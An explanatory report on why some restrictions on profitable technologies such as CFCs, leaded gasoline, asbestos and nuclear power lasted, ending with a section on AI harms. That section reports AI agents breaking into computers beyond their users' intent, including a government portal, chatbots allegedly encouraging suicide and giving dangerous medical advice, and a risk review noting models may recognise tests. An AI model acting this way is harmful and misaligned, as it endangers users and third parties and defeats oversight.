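Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. They reasoned from laboratory chemistry, since nobody had yet measured any loss. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 anyway, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Spray cans had accounted for about half of American CFC use, but the CFCs in them were easy to replace because other propellants were cheap.

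As chemists revised their estimates of reaction rates, the US National Academy of Sciences cut its projection of eventual ozone loss from about 16 percent in 1979 to 2–4 percent in 1984. Governments lost interest in further limits, and CFC use in refrigeration, foams and solvents kept growing.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected solar activity or winds that brought ozone-poor air from below.

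Research flights from southern Chile in August and September 1987 largely settled the question. As the aircraft flew into the polar vortex, its instruments recorded a steep rise in chlorine monoxide and a steep fall in ozone, and even small changes in one coincided with opposite changes in the other. The scientists announced their first results on September 30, two weeks after governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

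The spray-can bans and the original treaty therefore came before scientists had confirmed the cause of the ozone hole. As with lead in the 1970s, governments acted on a serious risk before it was fully proven. But the 1987 treaty required rich countries to cut CFCs by only half. They agreed to a complete phase-out in 1990, after scientists had confirmed the cause.

### DuPont's change of position

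DuPont, the largest producer, made about half of American CFCs and a quarter of the world's. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Meanwhile it opposed new limits. DuPont explained in a 1986 position statement that there had seemed to be time for more research, because CFC production was no longer growing and the company had expected any ozone loss to be gradual. *DU PONT*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, adds that the company suspended its research on substitutes after Ronald Reagan took office because it no longer expected political pressure.

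In September 1986 DuPont came out in support of international limits on CFCs, but it still opposed limits that applied only in the United States. In 1987 it told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis" to justify them. On March 4, 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the company stood by its 1975 promise but did not think the evidence called for drastic cuts. On March 15 an international panel of more than 100 scientists reported that CFCs were mainly to blame for the ozone hole and that ozone had also declined over the populated northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

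DuPont said it was following the science. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's money in the air*, argue that its economic interests also shaped the policy. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont had already identified promising alternatives. These would cost several times as much, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal. An international restriction could create a new and more profitable market for DuPont and a few other producers.

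DuPont also had to consider what would happen without a treaty. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued EPA for failing to regulate CFCs and won a settlement that set a deadline for EPA to decide. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* recounts that the Reagan administration knew US-only rules would put American companies at a disadvantage. Large refiners had supported tighter lead limits in 1982 for a similar reason.

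The economic explanation fits DuPont's first move better, because in September 1986 nobody had established the cause of the ozone hole. Scientific evidence better explains its second. DuPont's prospects in the substitute market can hardly have changed much between March 4 and March 24, 1988, but the panel's findings were new, and the company had publicly promised to act on such evidence.

The expected profits were also highly uncertain. The Los Angeles Times reported that substitutes for key uses were at least five years away and that DuPont faced intense competition from companies in Japan and elsewhere. Many customers eventually switched to hydrocarbons or water-based cleaning, which earned DuPont nothing.

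DuPont could keep its promise more easily because CFCs made up only about 2 percent of its sales in 1987, or about $600 million of $30 billion. The Ethyl Corporation, which depended far more on its lead additive, fought the limits on lead in court.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

The protocol limits each country's production and consumption of CFCs, defining consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Members meet every year and can tighten the limits as evidence and substitutes improve. They tightened them twice within five years.

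| Agreement | Cuts in CFC consumption |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level from mid-1989, 20% cut from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 |
| Final schedule for developing countries | Freeze from mid-1999, 50% from 2005, 85% from 2007, 100% from 2010 |

The first restrictions were mild enough to accept before substitutes were ready, but they showed chemical companies that a market for substitutes was coming. The phaseout went faster than the industry expected. In the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, a DuPont spokeswoman said the company hoped to phase out most CFCs by the end of the century if it could develop safe substitutes. Rich countries ended nearly all new CFC production for their own use by 1996.

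If the members of the Montreal Protocol cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a chemical that the protocol already covers, and the change binds every member. One objector therefore cannot block stricter limits, whereas a few countries have blocked controls on chrysotile asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year got ten extra years to comply. This grace period answered the objection that rich countries had caused most of the damage, while poorer ones were just beginning to buy refrigerators. It also allowed China and India to continue legal production long after it had ended in the United States.

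To discourage countries from staying out, the protocol bars members from trading CFCs with non-members and restricts imports of products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer places to buy CFCs or sell products containing them. This reduced the pressure that foreign competition usually puts on a restriction. Every country has since joined.

The treaty's members combined the trade limits with financial help. China and India had refused to join without it, and both joined after the members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay into the fund, which covers the extra costs developing countries face when they comply, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. It also paid CFC producers to close. In 1999, for example, it agreed to give China $150 million to shut down its CFC production in stages. Because the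 fund and the trade limits took effect at about the same time, it is hard to say which did more to bring countries in.

According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors pledged $5.14 billion between 1991 and 2025. The fund approved $4.49 billion in spending and paid out $3.90 billion. Ignoring inflation, the approved total is less than two years of CFC sales at late-1980s levels. Some of the money went to replacing other chemicals, so converting the CFC industry in poorer countries cost little compared with CFC sales.

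The fund now mainly helps countries give up the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) do less damage to ozone but still contain chlorine. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain none, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the members agreed to reduce them too. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reported that members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. An expert panel had estimated that the fund would need $1.2–1.7 billion, according to the Secretariat's record of an earlier meeting.

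### Allowances and the windfall tax

The United States met its first treaty limits by giving companies allowances to produce or import CFCs, based on their 1986 market shares. Companies could trade them, much as refineries traded lead rights. The allowances were free, and CFC prices would rise as tighter limits made the chemicals scarce. EPA estimated that producers could gain $1.8–7.2 billion by the end of the century. This was a form of compensation that customers would pay for through higher prices.

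Congress took back much of the windfall with an excise tax that began in 1990. The rate for the most common CFCs started at $1.37 a pound, more than the gases had cost before the limits, and rose to $5.35 by 1995. The tax made substitutes more competitive and gave owners of old equipment a reason to recycle their CFCs.

Smugglers also profited by avoiding both the tax and the limits. In the mid-1990s, thousands of tons of illegal CFCs entered the United States each year, many for car air conditioners. Some came from Russia, which was still producing them, and importers often labelled new gas as recycled to avoid the tax.

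In 1995 Tom DeLay, a Republican leader in the House of Representatives, introduced a bill to repeal the phase-out, and Arizona passed a law meant to legalise CFC production in the state. Neither had any practical effect. The main industry group opposed repeal because its members had spent heavily on substitutes and would have lost sales to cheap CFCs.

### The CFC-11 violation

By 2010 nearly all legal production of CFCs for uses that release them had ended worldwide. Emissions should then have kept falling as less and less gas remained in old refrigerators and foam. But in May 2018 Stephen Montzka, a scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used mainly in foam, had risen. Average emissions in 2014–2016 were about 13,000 tons a year, or 25 percent, above the 2002–2012 average. Leaks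 from old products could not plausibly explain the increase, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam manufacturers in China. Eighteen companies admitted using CFC-11, often because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan provided stronger evidence, recording spikes in CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used weather models to trace the polluted air to its source. In 2019 they reported that eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, had increased its emissions by about 7,000 tons a year, or 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

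Chinese authorities inspected foam makers, shut down illegal production and prosecuted some offenders. Global CFC-11 emissions fell from an average of about 69,000 tons a year in 2014–2018 to 52,000 in 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their level before the increase. Most of the violation therefore ended within about two years of its discovery, though it had gone on for at least five years before anyone reported it.

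Commercial demand had revived illegal production, which is some evidence for the demand-pull argument, but producers had to operate in secret and reached only a small fraction of the old market. Catching them depended on monitoring stations downwind. NOAA's summary of the 2022 international ozone assessment reports that scientists located the source of at least half of the unexpected emissions. They could not trace the rest, partly because large areas of the world have no suitable stations.

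That gap may grow. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warned that scientists were losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Two months later, the treaty's members discussed new stations for detecting banned gases but could not agree on arrangements for the host countries.

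### The condition of the ozone layer

The treaty's members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level, before the hole appeared, by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery takes decades because CFCs already in the air break down slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that since about 2000, ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to their levels before the ozone hole. The full text of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

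The size of the ozone hole in any one year depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and said recovery was still on track. The same weather with the chlorine levels of 2000 would have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger.

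A legal exemption still lets chemical companies use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other products. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only about 0.5 percent of the substances would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from this use are delaying the ozone layer's recovery.

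## Which conditions went with lasting restrictions

The Montreal Protocol had early limits, a tightening schedule, money for poorer countries and the support of the largest producer. This case alone can't show which of these made it last, so the table compares it with the other cases, including the failures. "Accident risk" means that a government restricted nuclear power without measured harm from its own reactors.

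| Restriction | Stakes at the start | Evidence of harm at the start | Schedule | Compensation | Substitutes | Split among incumbents | How hard to undo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US leaded gasoline, 1973–96 | Most gasoline sold | Disputed | Tightening steps, over 20 years | Tradable lead rights | Unleaded fuel, after refinery investment | Yes | Hard | Held |
| CFCs, 1987 | $2.7 billion a year | Serious risk, cause unconfirmed | Tightening steps, 9 years in rich countries | Fund for poorer countries, free US allowances | Ready for spray cans, years away for much else | Yes | Hard | Held |
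| French and EU asbestos, 1997–2005 | Tens of thousands of tons a year in France | Strong | Months in France, over 5 years in the EU | Little or none | Other fibres | No clear sign | Hard | Held |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | About €6 billion a year | Accident risk | Closing dates, 11 years | €2.4 billion, ten years later | Coal, imports, renewables | Not at first | Hard once dismantling began | Held |
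| Italian nuclear power, 1987 | 5% of electricity | Accident risk | None, took about 3 years | Customers repaid the utility | Imports and other plants | One state-owned utility | Hard | Held |
| US leaded gasoline, 1925 | Small sales, large expected profits | Worker deaths, public harm unproven | None | None | Alcohol and benzene blends, probably dearer | No | Easy | Failed in 1926 |
| US asbestos, 1989 | Shrinking but profitable | Strong | Three stages, 7 years | None | For most uses | No clear sign | Easy | Failed in court, 1991 |
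| German nuclear power, 2002 | 30% of electricity | Accident risk | Output limits, about 20 years | Production rights | Coal, imports, renewables | No | Easy | Failed: extension in 2010 |
| Swedish nuclear power, 1980 | Six reactors, later twelve | Accident risk | 30 years | For the two reactors the state closed | Limited | No | Easy | Failed: repeal in 2010 |
| Belgian nuclear power, 2003 | Over half of electricity | Accident risk | 22 years | None | Limited | Operator later wanted to leave | Easy until closures began | Failed: repeal in 2025 |
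| US chrysotile, 2024 | Tiny | Strong | Up to 13 years | None | Available after plant conversion | No clear sign | Harder each year | Surviving so far |
| Brazilian asbestos, 2017 | Top-ten market, large mine | Strong | None | None | Other fibres | No clear sign | Easy for the mine | Ban on use surviving so far, mining ban failed for years |
| Taiwanese nuclear power, 2016 | Six reactors | Accident risk | 9 years | None | Mainly gas | One state-owned utility | Moderately hard | All closed, restart under review |
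| Spanish nuclear power, 2019 | 20% of electricity | Accident risk | 16 years | None | Gas and renewables | No | Easy | First closures postponed |
| New Swiss reactors, 2017 | No company close to building | Accident risk | No closing dates | None | Existing reactors | No | Easy | Surviving so far, vote in 2027 |

Five of these restrictions held, five failed, and five are too recent or too unsettled to count. A condition is necessary if no restriction held without it, and sufficient if every restriction that had it held. One clear exception is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary or isn't sufficient, but five successes can't prove that it is. Two conditions may also work together when neither works alone.

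### Health evidence and alarming events

Evidence of harm to health was neither necessary nor sufficient for a restriction to last. Germany and Italy gave up nuclear power without measured harm to health in either country. The 1989 asbestos ban failed even though doctors had described asbestosis more than sixty years earlier.

Evidence mattered at particular moments. New findings on lead made repealing restrictions on it harder to defend in 1982, and DuPont decided to stop making CFCs days after an international panel reported in 1988. The amount of evidence needed depended on the law, which required far more from EPA for asbestos than for lead.

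The last uses of a technology can persist despite strong evidence of harm. *The Effect of Leaded Gasoline on Elderly Mortality* examined motor racing, where exemptions kept leaded fuel in use. It found that racing with leaded fuel raised lead levels in the air, the rate of elevated blood lead, and elderly deaths. It estimated the damage at more than $1,100 per gram of lead added to gasoline, whereas refineries in the early 1980s traded the right to use a gram for less than a cent.

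A frightening event may do more to bring about restrictions than years of accumulating evidence. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the ozone hole set off political action before scientists had explained it, because the image of a hole drew attention that a gradual decline could not have. AI Impacts points out that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, but it is unsure how much such disasters cause opposition and how much they just give opponents a memorable example. Such events seem to better explain why restrictions begin than why they last, since several failed restrictions also followed alarming events. Workers died before the 1925 halt on leaded gasoline, and the Three Mile Island accident came a year before Sweden's referendum.

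### Schedules

Slow phasing was also neither necessary nor sufficient for a restriction to last. France banned asbestos within months and Italy closed its nuclear reactors without a formal schedule, and both restrictions held. Sweden and Belgium allowed decades to phase out nuclear power, and both repealed their phase-outs.

The successful phase-outs required firms to act early, unlike the Swedish and Belgian nuclear exits. CFC producers faced a freeze within two years of the treaty, and eight German reactors never restarted after the 2011 decision. Many firms had already adapted by the time opponents had a good chance of repealing the restrictions.

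Phasing in a restriction does not help it last if a court rejects the rule before firms have adapted. A court rejected the 1989 asbestos ban despite its staged timetable. The same court's ruling on methylene chloride in September 2026 had a similar effect. According to Jones, companies no longer had to follow that rule's prohibitions, phase-outs or exposure limits.

### Compensation

Where restrictions held, compensation to companies was often small, late or absent. US refiners got no public money, and Germany settled with its nuclear operators ten years after deciding to close their plants. Sweden paid for the reactors it closed but later repealed its nuclear phase-out. In the US asbestos industry, most of the money went from manufacturers and their insurers to people who said asbestos had harmed them.

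Compensation plays a bigger role in a larger sample. *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out* (Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2024) covers every national pledge to stop using coal power by a specified date. Of the 43 pledges, 23 came with compensation. Every country with at least 20 gigawatts of coal plants and a relatively ambitious pledge planned to pay compensation. The 20 countries that planned none all had smaller fleets and little or no coal mining.

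Each pledge's ambition was measured by comparing emissions under the pledge with emissions if plants retired at the usual national age. Planned compensation averaged about $37.50 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided and totaled about $209 billion worldwide. So governments tend to offer more compensation when they close more plants and close them sooner.

This is good evidence of what governments think they need to offer, but weaker evidence of what makes a restriction last, because most of the pledged closing dates have not yet arrived and a government that has promised money can still change its mind about coal.

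Germany shows that the amount of compensation depends heavily on who stands to lose. It has pledged more than €40 billion to coal regions, companies and workers, while its nuclear operators got €2.4 billion for their losses. Both industries had powerful owners, but coal also had mining districts whose voters expected to suffer. Nuclear plants also supported some towns, but on a much smaller scale. Nacke and colleagues found that 65 percent of coal compensation outside the international deals with Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa was for regional development, 23 percent was for mining and power companies, and only 6 percent was for unemployment support and retraining.

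### Substitutes and residual uses

Every technology whose restrictions held had substitutes, so substitutes may be necessary for a restriction to last. This pattern is partly true by definition, because people who stop using something valuable will usually do something else instead. But the substitutes did not have to be ready or safe. Governments agreed to cut CFCs when replacements for important uses were at least five years away, and Germany replaced much of its nuclear power with coal, which did serious harm to people's health.

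Better refining equipment was the main substitute for lead in gasoline. Newell and Rogers report that other additives supplied about a third of the octane lost in the final lead cuts. Isomerization, which rearranges fuel molecules, supplied about 40 percent, and other refining processes supplied most of the rest. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, cites a 1974 estimate, taken from a newspaper report, that unleaded gasoline would require $8–15 billion of investment in refineries (EDF 2011). Refiners could afford the change partly because they had many years to make it.

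Having substitutes was not enough to make a restriction last. Restrictions on leaded gasoline and asbestos both failed, even though alcohol and benzene blends existed in 1925 and companies could replace asbestos in most products by 1989.

Residual uses fit the pattern better. Small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, and chlorine plants in North America and Europe got extra time to comply, because neither could switch easily. Regulators could let these users continue and keep the rest of the restriction. An exemption can outlast the need for it, so residual use doesn't prove that no substitute was available.

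### Divided industries and costly reversals

Restrictions could last even when incumbents were united against them. All four German nuclear operators lobbied for the 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes and went to court after the 2011 phase-out law. The two restrictions with a clear split among incumbents also lasted, and the split mattered most when the restrictions were under attack. Large refiners opposed a return to looser limits on lead in gasoline in 1982, and CFC companies that had invested in substitutes opposed repeal in 1995.

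Courts sometimes helped the firms that had adapted. In the 1983 ruling on small refineries (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983), the judges agreed that fairness and efficiency both favoured the same lead limit for all refineries, and accepted that small refineries could meet it by trading ingredients with larger ones.

All five restrictions that held became hard to undo. This may be because they lasted, since any restriction that lasts long enough will lead firms to scrap old equipment and buy new. But American refiners had invested in unleaded fuel before the Reagan administration proposed to relax the limits, and German operators had spent a decade preparing for closure before the 2022 energy crisis. Before Germany extended reactor lifetimes in 2010, by contrast, almost every reactor was still working and had staff. Investment therefore probably helped the restrictions survive, as well as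 resulting from their survival.

Taiwan's nuclear restart plan suggests that closing plants isn't enough to make a restriction last. A shutdown is much easier to reverse if the owner still has the equipment and is willing to run it.

### Patashnik on what happens after enactment

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to major US reforms, including airline deregulation and emissions trading, after Congress passed them. He argues that lasting reforms destroy the old arrangement of interests around a policy. In a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, he said a reform can do this by creating supporters with a stake in it, leading firms or consumers to make investments that depend on it, and weakening or dividing its opponents.

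This predicts the history of leaded gasoline and CFCs very well. It also explains why Germany's 2011 nuclear exit lasted and its 2002 limits did not, since only the 2011 law made operators reorganise their businesses. Sweden's distant phase-out deadline created no new supporters in industry and let reactor owners continue much as before.

The cases support two other predictions by Patashnik. He gives little weight to opinion polls taken when a law passes, and Germany's nuclear exit survived after most voters turned against it. He also thinks laws are safer when both main parties vote for them. Germany's large parties all backed the 2011 law but had fought over the 2002 limits.

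Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, add that a policy can undermine itself. They advise analysts to consider before enactment whether a policy will build support or provoke opposition. Nuclear exits risk undermining themselves because closing a plant makes a country more exposed to the price of other fuels. In Spain, fear of price spikes helped persuade the government to postpone closures.

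The cases fit less well with Patashnik's claim that laws are most vulnerable in their first decade. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out after 22 years and Sweden after 30, but neither law required much of plant owners in its first ten years. A phase-out may become most vulnerable when owners first have to close a plant, rather than when parliament votes.

### Trebilcock on compensating losers

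In *The political economy of policy transitions*, the legal scholar Michael Trebilcock argues that governments can overcome entrenched interests if they reduce the losses from change and appeal to voters' values. To limit those losses, they can pay the losers, exempt what already exists, or introduce the change gradually. He rejects the view in public choice theory, which applies economics to politics, that alliances of politicians, officials and industries can nearly always block reform.

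Trebilcock's main example is Britain's abolition of slavery in most of its colonies. The 1833 act paid slave owners £20 million, almost 40 percent of the government's annual budget. It immediately freed only children under six. Other enslaved people became "apprentices" and had to wait until 1838 or 1840 for their freedom. According to an excerpt from his book *Dealing with Losers* in Policy Options, many abolitionists accepted these terms because plantation owners had strong support in the House of Lords.

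Many restrictions in the table included similar concessions. Drivers could keep old cars that used leaded gasoline, European building owners could keep asbestos already in place, and existing Swiss reactors could keep running. Germany's 2002 agreement fits Trebilcock's argument especially well, because the operators consented in exchange for the production rights.

But that agreement lasted only eight years. Trebilcock's argument is mainly about getting a reform passed, and concessions that help a law pass may leave its opponents strong enough to weaken it later. If phasing and exemptions count as concessions, as well as money, almost every restriction in the table came with some, including most of the failures, so the theory does little to distinguish the failures from the successes.

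### Oye and Maxwell on regulation that pays

Oye and Maxwell (1994) argue in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* that regulation works best when the companies it regulates benefit from it. They call such situations "Stiglerian", after the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own advantage. In these situations, the costs of regulation fall on many people who each lose little, so the regulation is stable.

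In "Olsonian" situations, named after the economist Mancur Olson, a few companies bear the costs of a regulation while its benefits are spread across the public. The regulation is unstable because the companies have more reason to organise than the public does. Oye and Maxwell suggest that compensating the companies can give them an incentive to support the regulation.

The CFC phase-out comes close to the Stiglerian pattern. Maxwell and Briscoe report that producers expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs. Customers could tolerate the higher prices because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Fewer than half a dozen large producers shared most of the benefit. In an earlier paper, *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests* (1993), Oye and Maxwell called this process "cartelization by regulation" and acknowledged that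 it can hurt consumers and firms that want to enter the market.

The benefits were smaller than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards, which cost DuPont the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress also taxed the windfall and restricted some of the substitutes. But by then DuPont had committed to the phase-out, so expected profits may matter more than actual ones.

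The nuclear exits fit Oye and Maxwell's account less well. Germany's was Olsonian, since a few companies faced large losses and the public shared the benefit of lower accident risk. Yet the 2002 version failed even though it offered compensation from the start, and the 2011 version held despite taking away valuable rights before compensating the operators. Oye and Maxwell could reply that the operators had been paid by the time the 2022 crisis tested the exit. That might explain why they didn't campaign for a reversal, but not how the law survived its first ten years, before the payments.

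The CFC case is also a weak test of their theory, because the Montreal Protocol was one of the cases they used to develop it. Coglianese considers Stigler's own theory an important contribution, but thinks Stigler exaggerated the power of business and did not rule out other explanations, including that regulators were serving the public.

Patashnik's account fits the cases best overall. It covers both firms that gain from a restriction and firms that lose at first but adapt until they no longer want to fight it.

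### Had the technologies already lost their value?

Defenders of the demand-pull argument could reasonably reply that these restrictions may have lasted because the technologies were already in decline. If customers are leaving anyway, a ban can last for decades without having to resist much demand.

The final US ban on leaded gasoline is weak evidence that restrictions can hold despite strong demand, because hardly anyone still bought the fuel by 1996. The rule that imposed the ban (EPA 1996) also reduced regulation by ending record-keeping duties for refiners and the requirement for "unleaded fuel only" labels in new cars.

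This argument is weaker against the earlier limits, because the Clean Air Act had itself caused much of the fall in demand. The additive was also still valuable enough for the industry to defend, and EDF counts three attempts to reverse the phase-out, in 1978, 1982 and 1985.

For US asbestos, the objection is almost entirely right. Gelman calls the 2024 rule the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal, but by then the market had almost vanished. The French ban is stronger evidence, because French factories were still using tens of thousands of tons a year when it took effect. But use was already falling, and manufacturers could see substitutes working in neighbouring countries, so the ban cost them less than it would have cost manufacturers in the first country to ban asbestos.

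Lower profits help to explain why DuPont gave in to restrictions on CFCs, but not why use fell worldwide, because CFCs were still very useful to customers. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using them in spray cans, three years before the US ban. Other companies followed, and as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business was at risk. American producers then had too much capacity and could not raise prices faster than inflation for more than a decade. But demand was growing again by the mid-1980s, and DuPont expected it to keep rising by several percent a year.

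The objection is weakest for Germany's nuclear exit in 2011, when the reactors were making large profits and had just gained the right to run for about 12 more years. Their value fell later as electricity prices dropped, then rose sharply in 2022, but Germany did not reverse the exit. By then only three reactors were left, so there was less to gain from a reversal. Italy gave up much less in 1987, although its utility wanted to build new reactors two decades later.

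The objection shows that not all of these bans overcame strong demand, but it doesn't show that demand always prevails, because several restrictions began while the technology was valuable and then reduced that value. These cases don't refute the narrower claim by Barnett and colleagues, however. None of the technologies was irreplaceable, so they can't show whether a restriction would last if people had no tolerable substitute.

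### A small, hand-picked sample

Fifteen restrictions are too few to separate six explanations. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and most never occur in the table, so several explanations could fit equally well. Some entries are also matters of judgement, such as whether evidence was "strong" or an industry was split.

The cases are also not independent. The same accidents and, later, the same energy crisis influenced the nuclear exits. EPA led or took part in four of the restrictions, and companies and officials learned from earlier disputes. The fifteen cases therefore provide less information than fifteen unrelated ones would.

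A bigger problem is that the cases were chosen because their restrictions were known to have lasted, or because they make a useful contrast. Patashnik warns of the same bias in beliefs about government programmes, which people think last forever because they notice the survivors and forget the rest.

He cites research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell that gives a rough baseline. In each of its first ten years, a US government programme had about a 1 percent chance of being terminated, and a 4 to 5 percent chance of being either terminated or substantially changed. At those rates, about 90 percent of programmes would still exist after ten years, and 60 to 66 percent would be largely unchanged, so lasting a decade is not very impressive. Restrictions on profitable products may be more fragile, though, because spending programmes have recipients who defend them.

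Survival under attack is better evidence than age that a restriction is durable. The lead limits, the French asbestos ban, the CFC treaty and both lasting nuclear exits all faced serious attempts to weaken or end them. But a random sample of all restrictions on profitable products would probably include more failures like the methylene chloride rule, many of them too obscure for anyone to have studied.

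## Evidence of harm and legal liability in the case of AI

The evidence of harm from AI is only partly comparable to the evidence against leaded gasoline and asbestos. For leaded gasoline, blood tests showed exposure, the relation between dose and harm was known, and improvement was visible once controls began. Asbestos was linked to mesothelioma, a cancer that rarely has another cause.

Some harms from AI have already happened, or people claim in court that they have. Others are forecasts, the main one being that humans could lose control of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

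### Harms alleged or recorded so far

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceptively calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and given dangerous medical advice. The complaints also cover "rogue" agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and have broken into computers without their users intending it.

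*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general who sued are Republicans. Florida had already sued in June. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a similar case against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

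Dozens of private suits make more specific claims. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. It says he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. Two other clients say months of using the chatbot made them psychotic. The Miami Herald reports that families of victims of a mass shooting in Canada accuse OpenAI of knowing about the attacker's plans eight months beforehand and not warning the police. These accounts come from the plaintiffs' side, and OpenAI disputes its liability.

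The agent incidents are better established because OpenAI has published many of them itself. Fortune counted 19 by mid-October 2026. In one, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June, and the government did not learn of it until September.

### How the evidence compares with lead and asbestos

Chat logs record a user's exposure to a chatbot word by word, in far more detail than a shipyard worker could remember about exposure to asbestos dust. Florida prosecutors reviewed such logs before opening a criminal investigation into a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The effect of the conversations on the user is much harder to measure.

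It is also unclear whether heavier chatbot use causes more harm. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so some may have used it more because they were already lonely.

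Counting deaths among users is unlikely to show whether chatbots affect suicide rates. In October 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. About 9 people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year, so a group that size would include roughly 70,000 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the rate by 1 percent, they would cause about 700 more deaths a year, which would be very hard to detect in national statistics. Any suicides they prevented would be just as hard to detect.

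Whether outcomes improve after controls take effect should be easier to study with AI, because companies change their models every few months. OpenAI said in October 2025 that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. But OpenAI was assessing its own model's replies, not their effects on users, whereas the national blood-lead survey was a government measurement of lead in people's blood.

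Chatbots have no known signature disease either. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, points out that many factors influence a suicide, so courts must examine causation case by case. Causation is easier to trace in some other claims. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on parents who say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. If the logs show that schedule and she followed it, the link between the chatbot's advice and her death is fairly direct. Computer break-ins may come closest to a signature harm, since investigators can sometimes trace them to a particular company's AI agent.

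### Forecasts of catastrophe

The evidence is much weaker for misalignment, the harm that worries many AI researchers most. Misalignment means that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised its rating of this risk in its own systems from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways the rating could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

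Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this assessment for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They had only Anthropic's internal report to review. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing.

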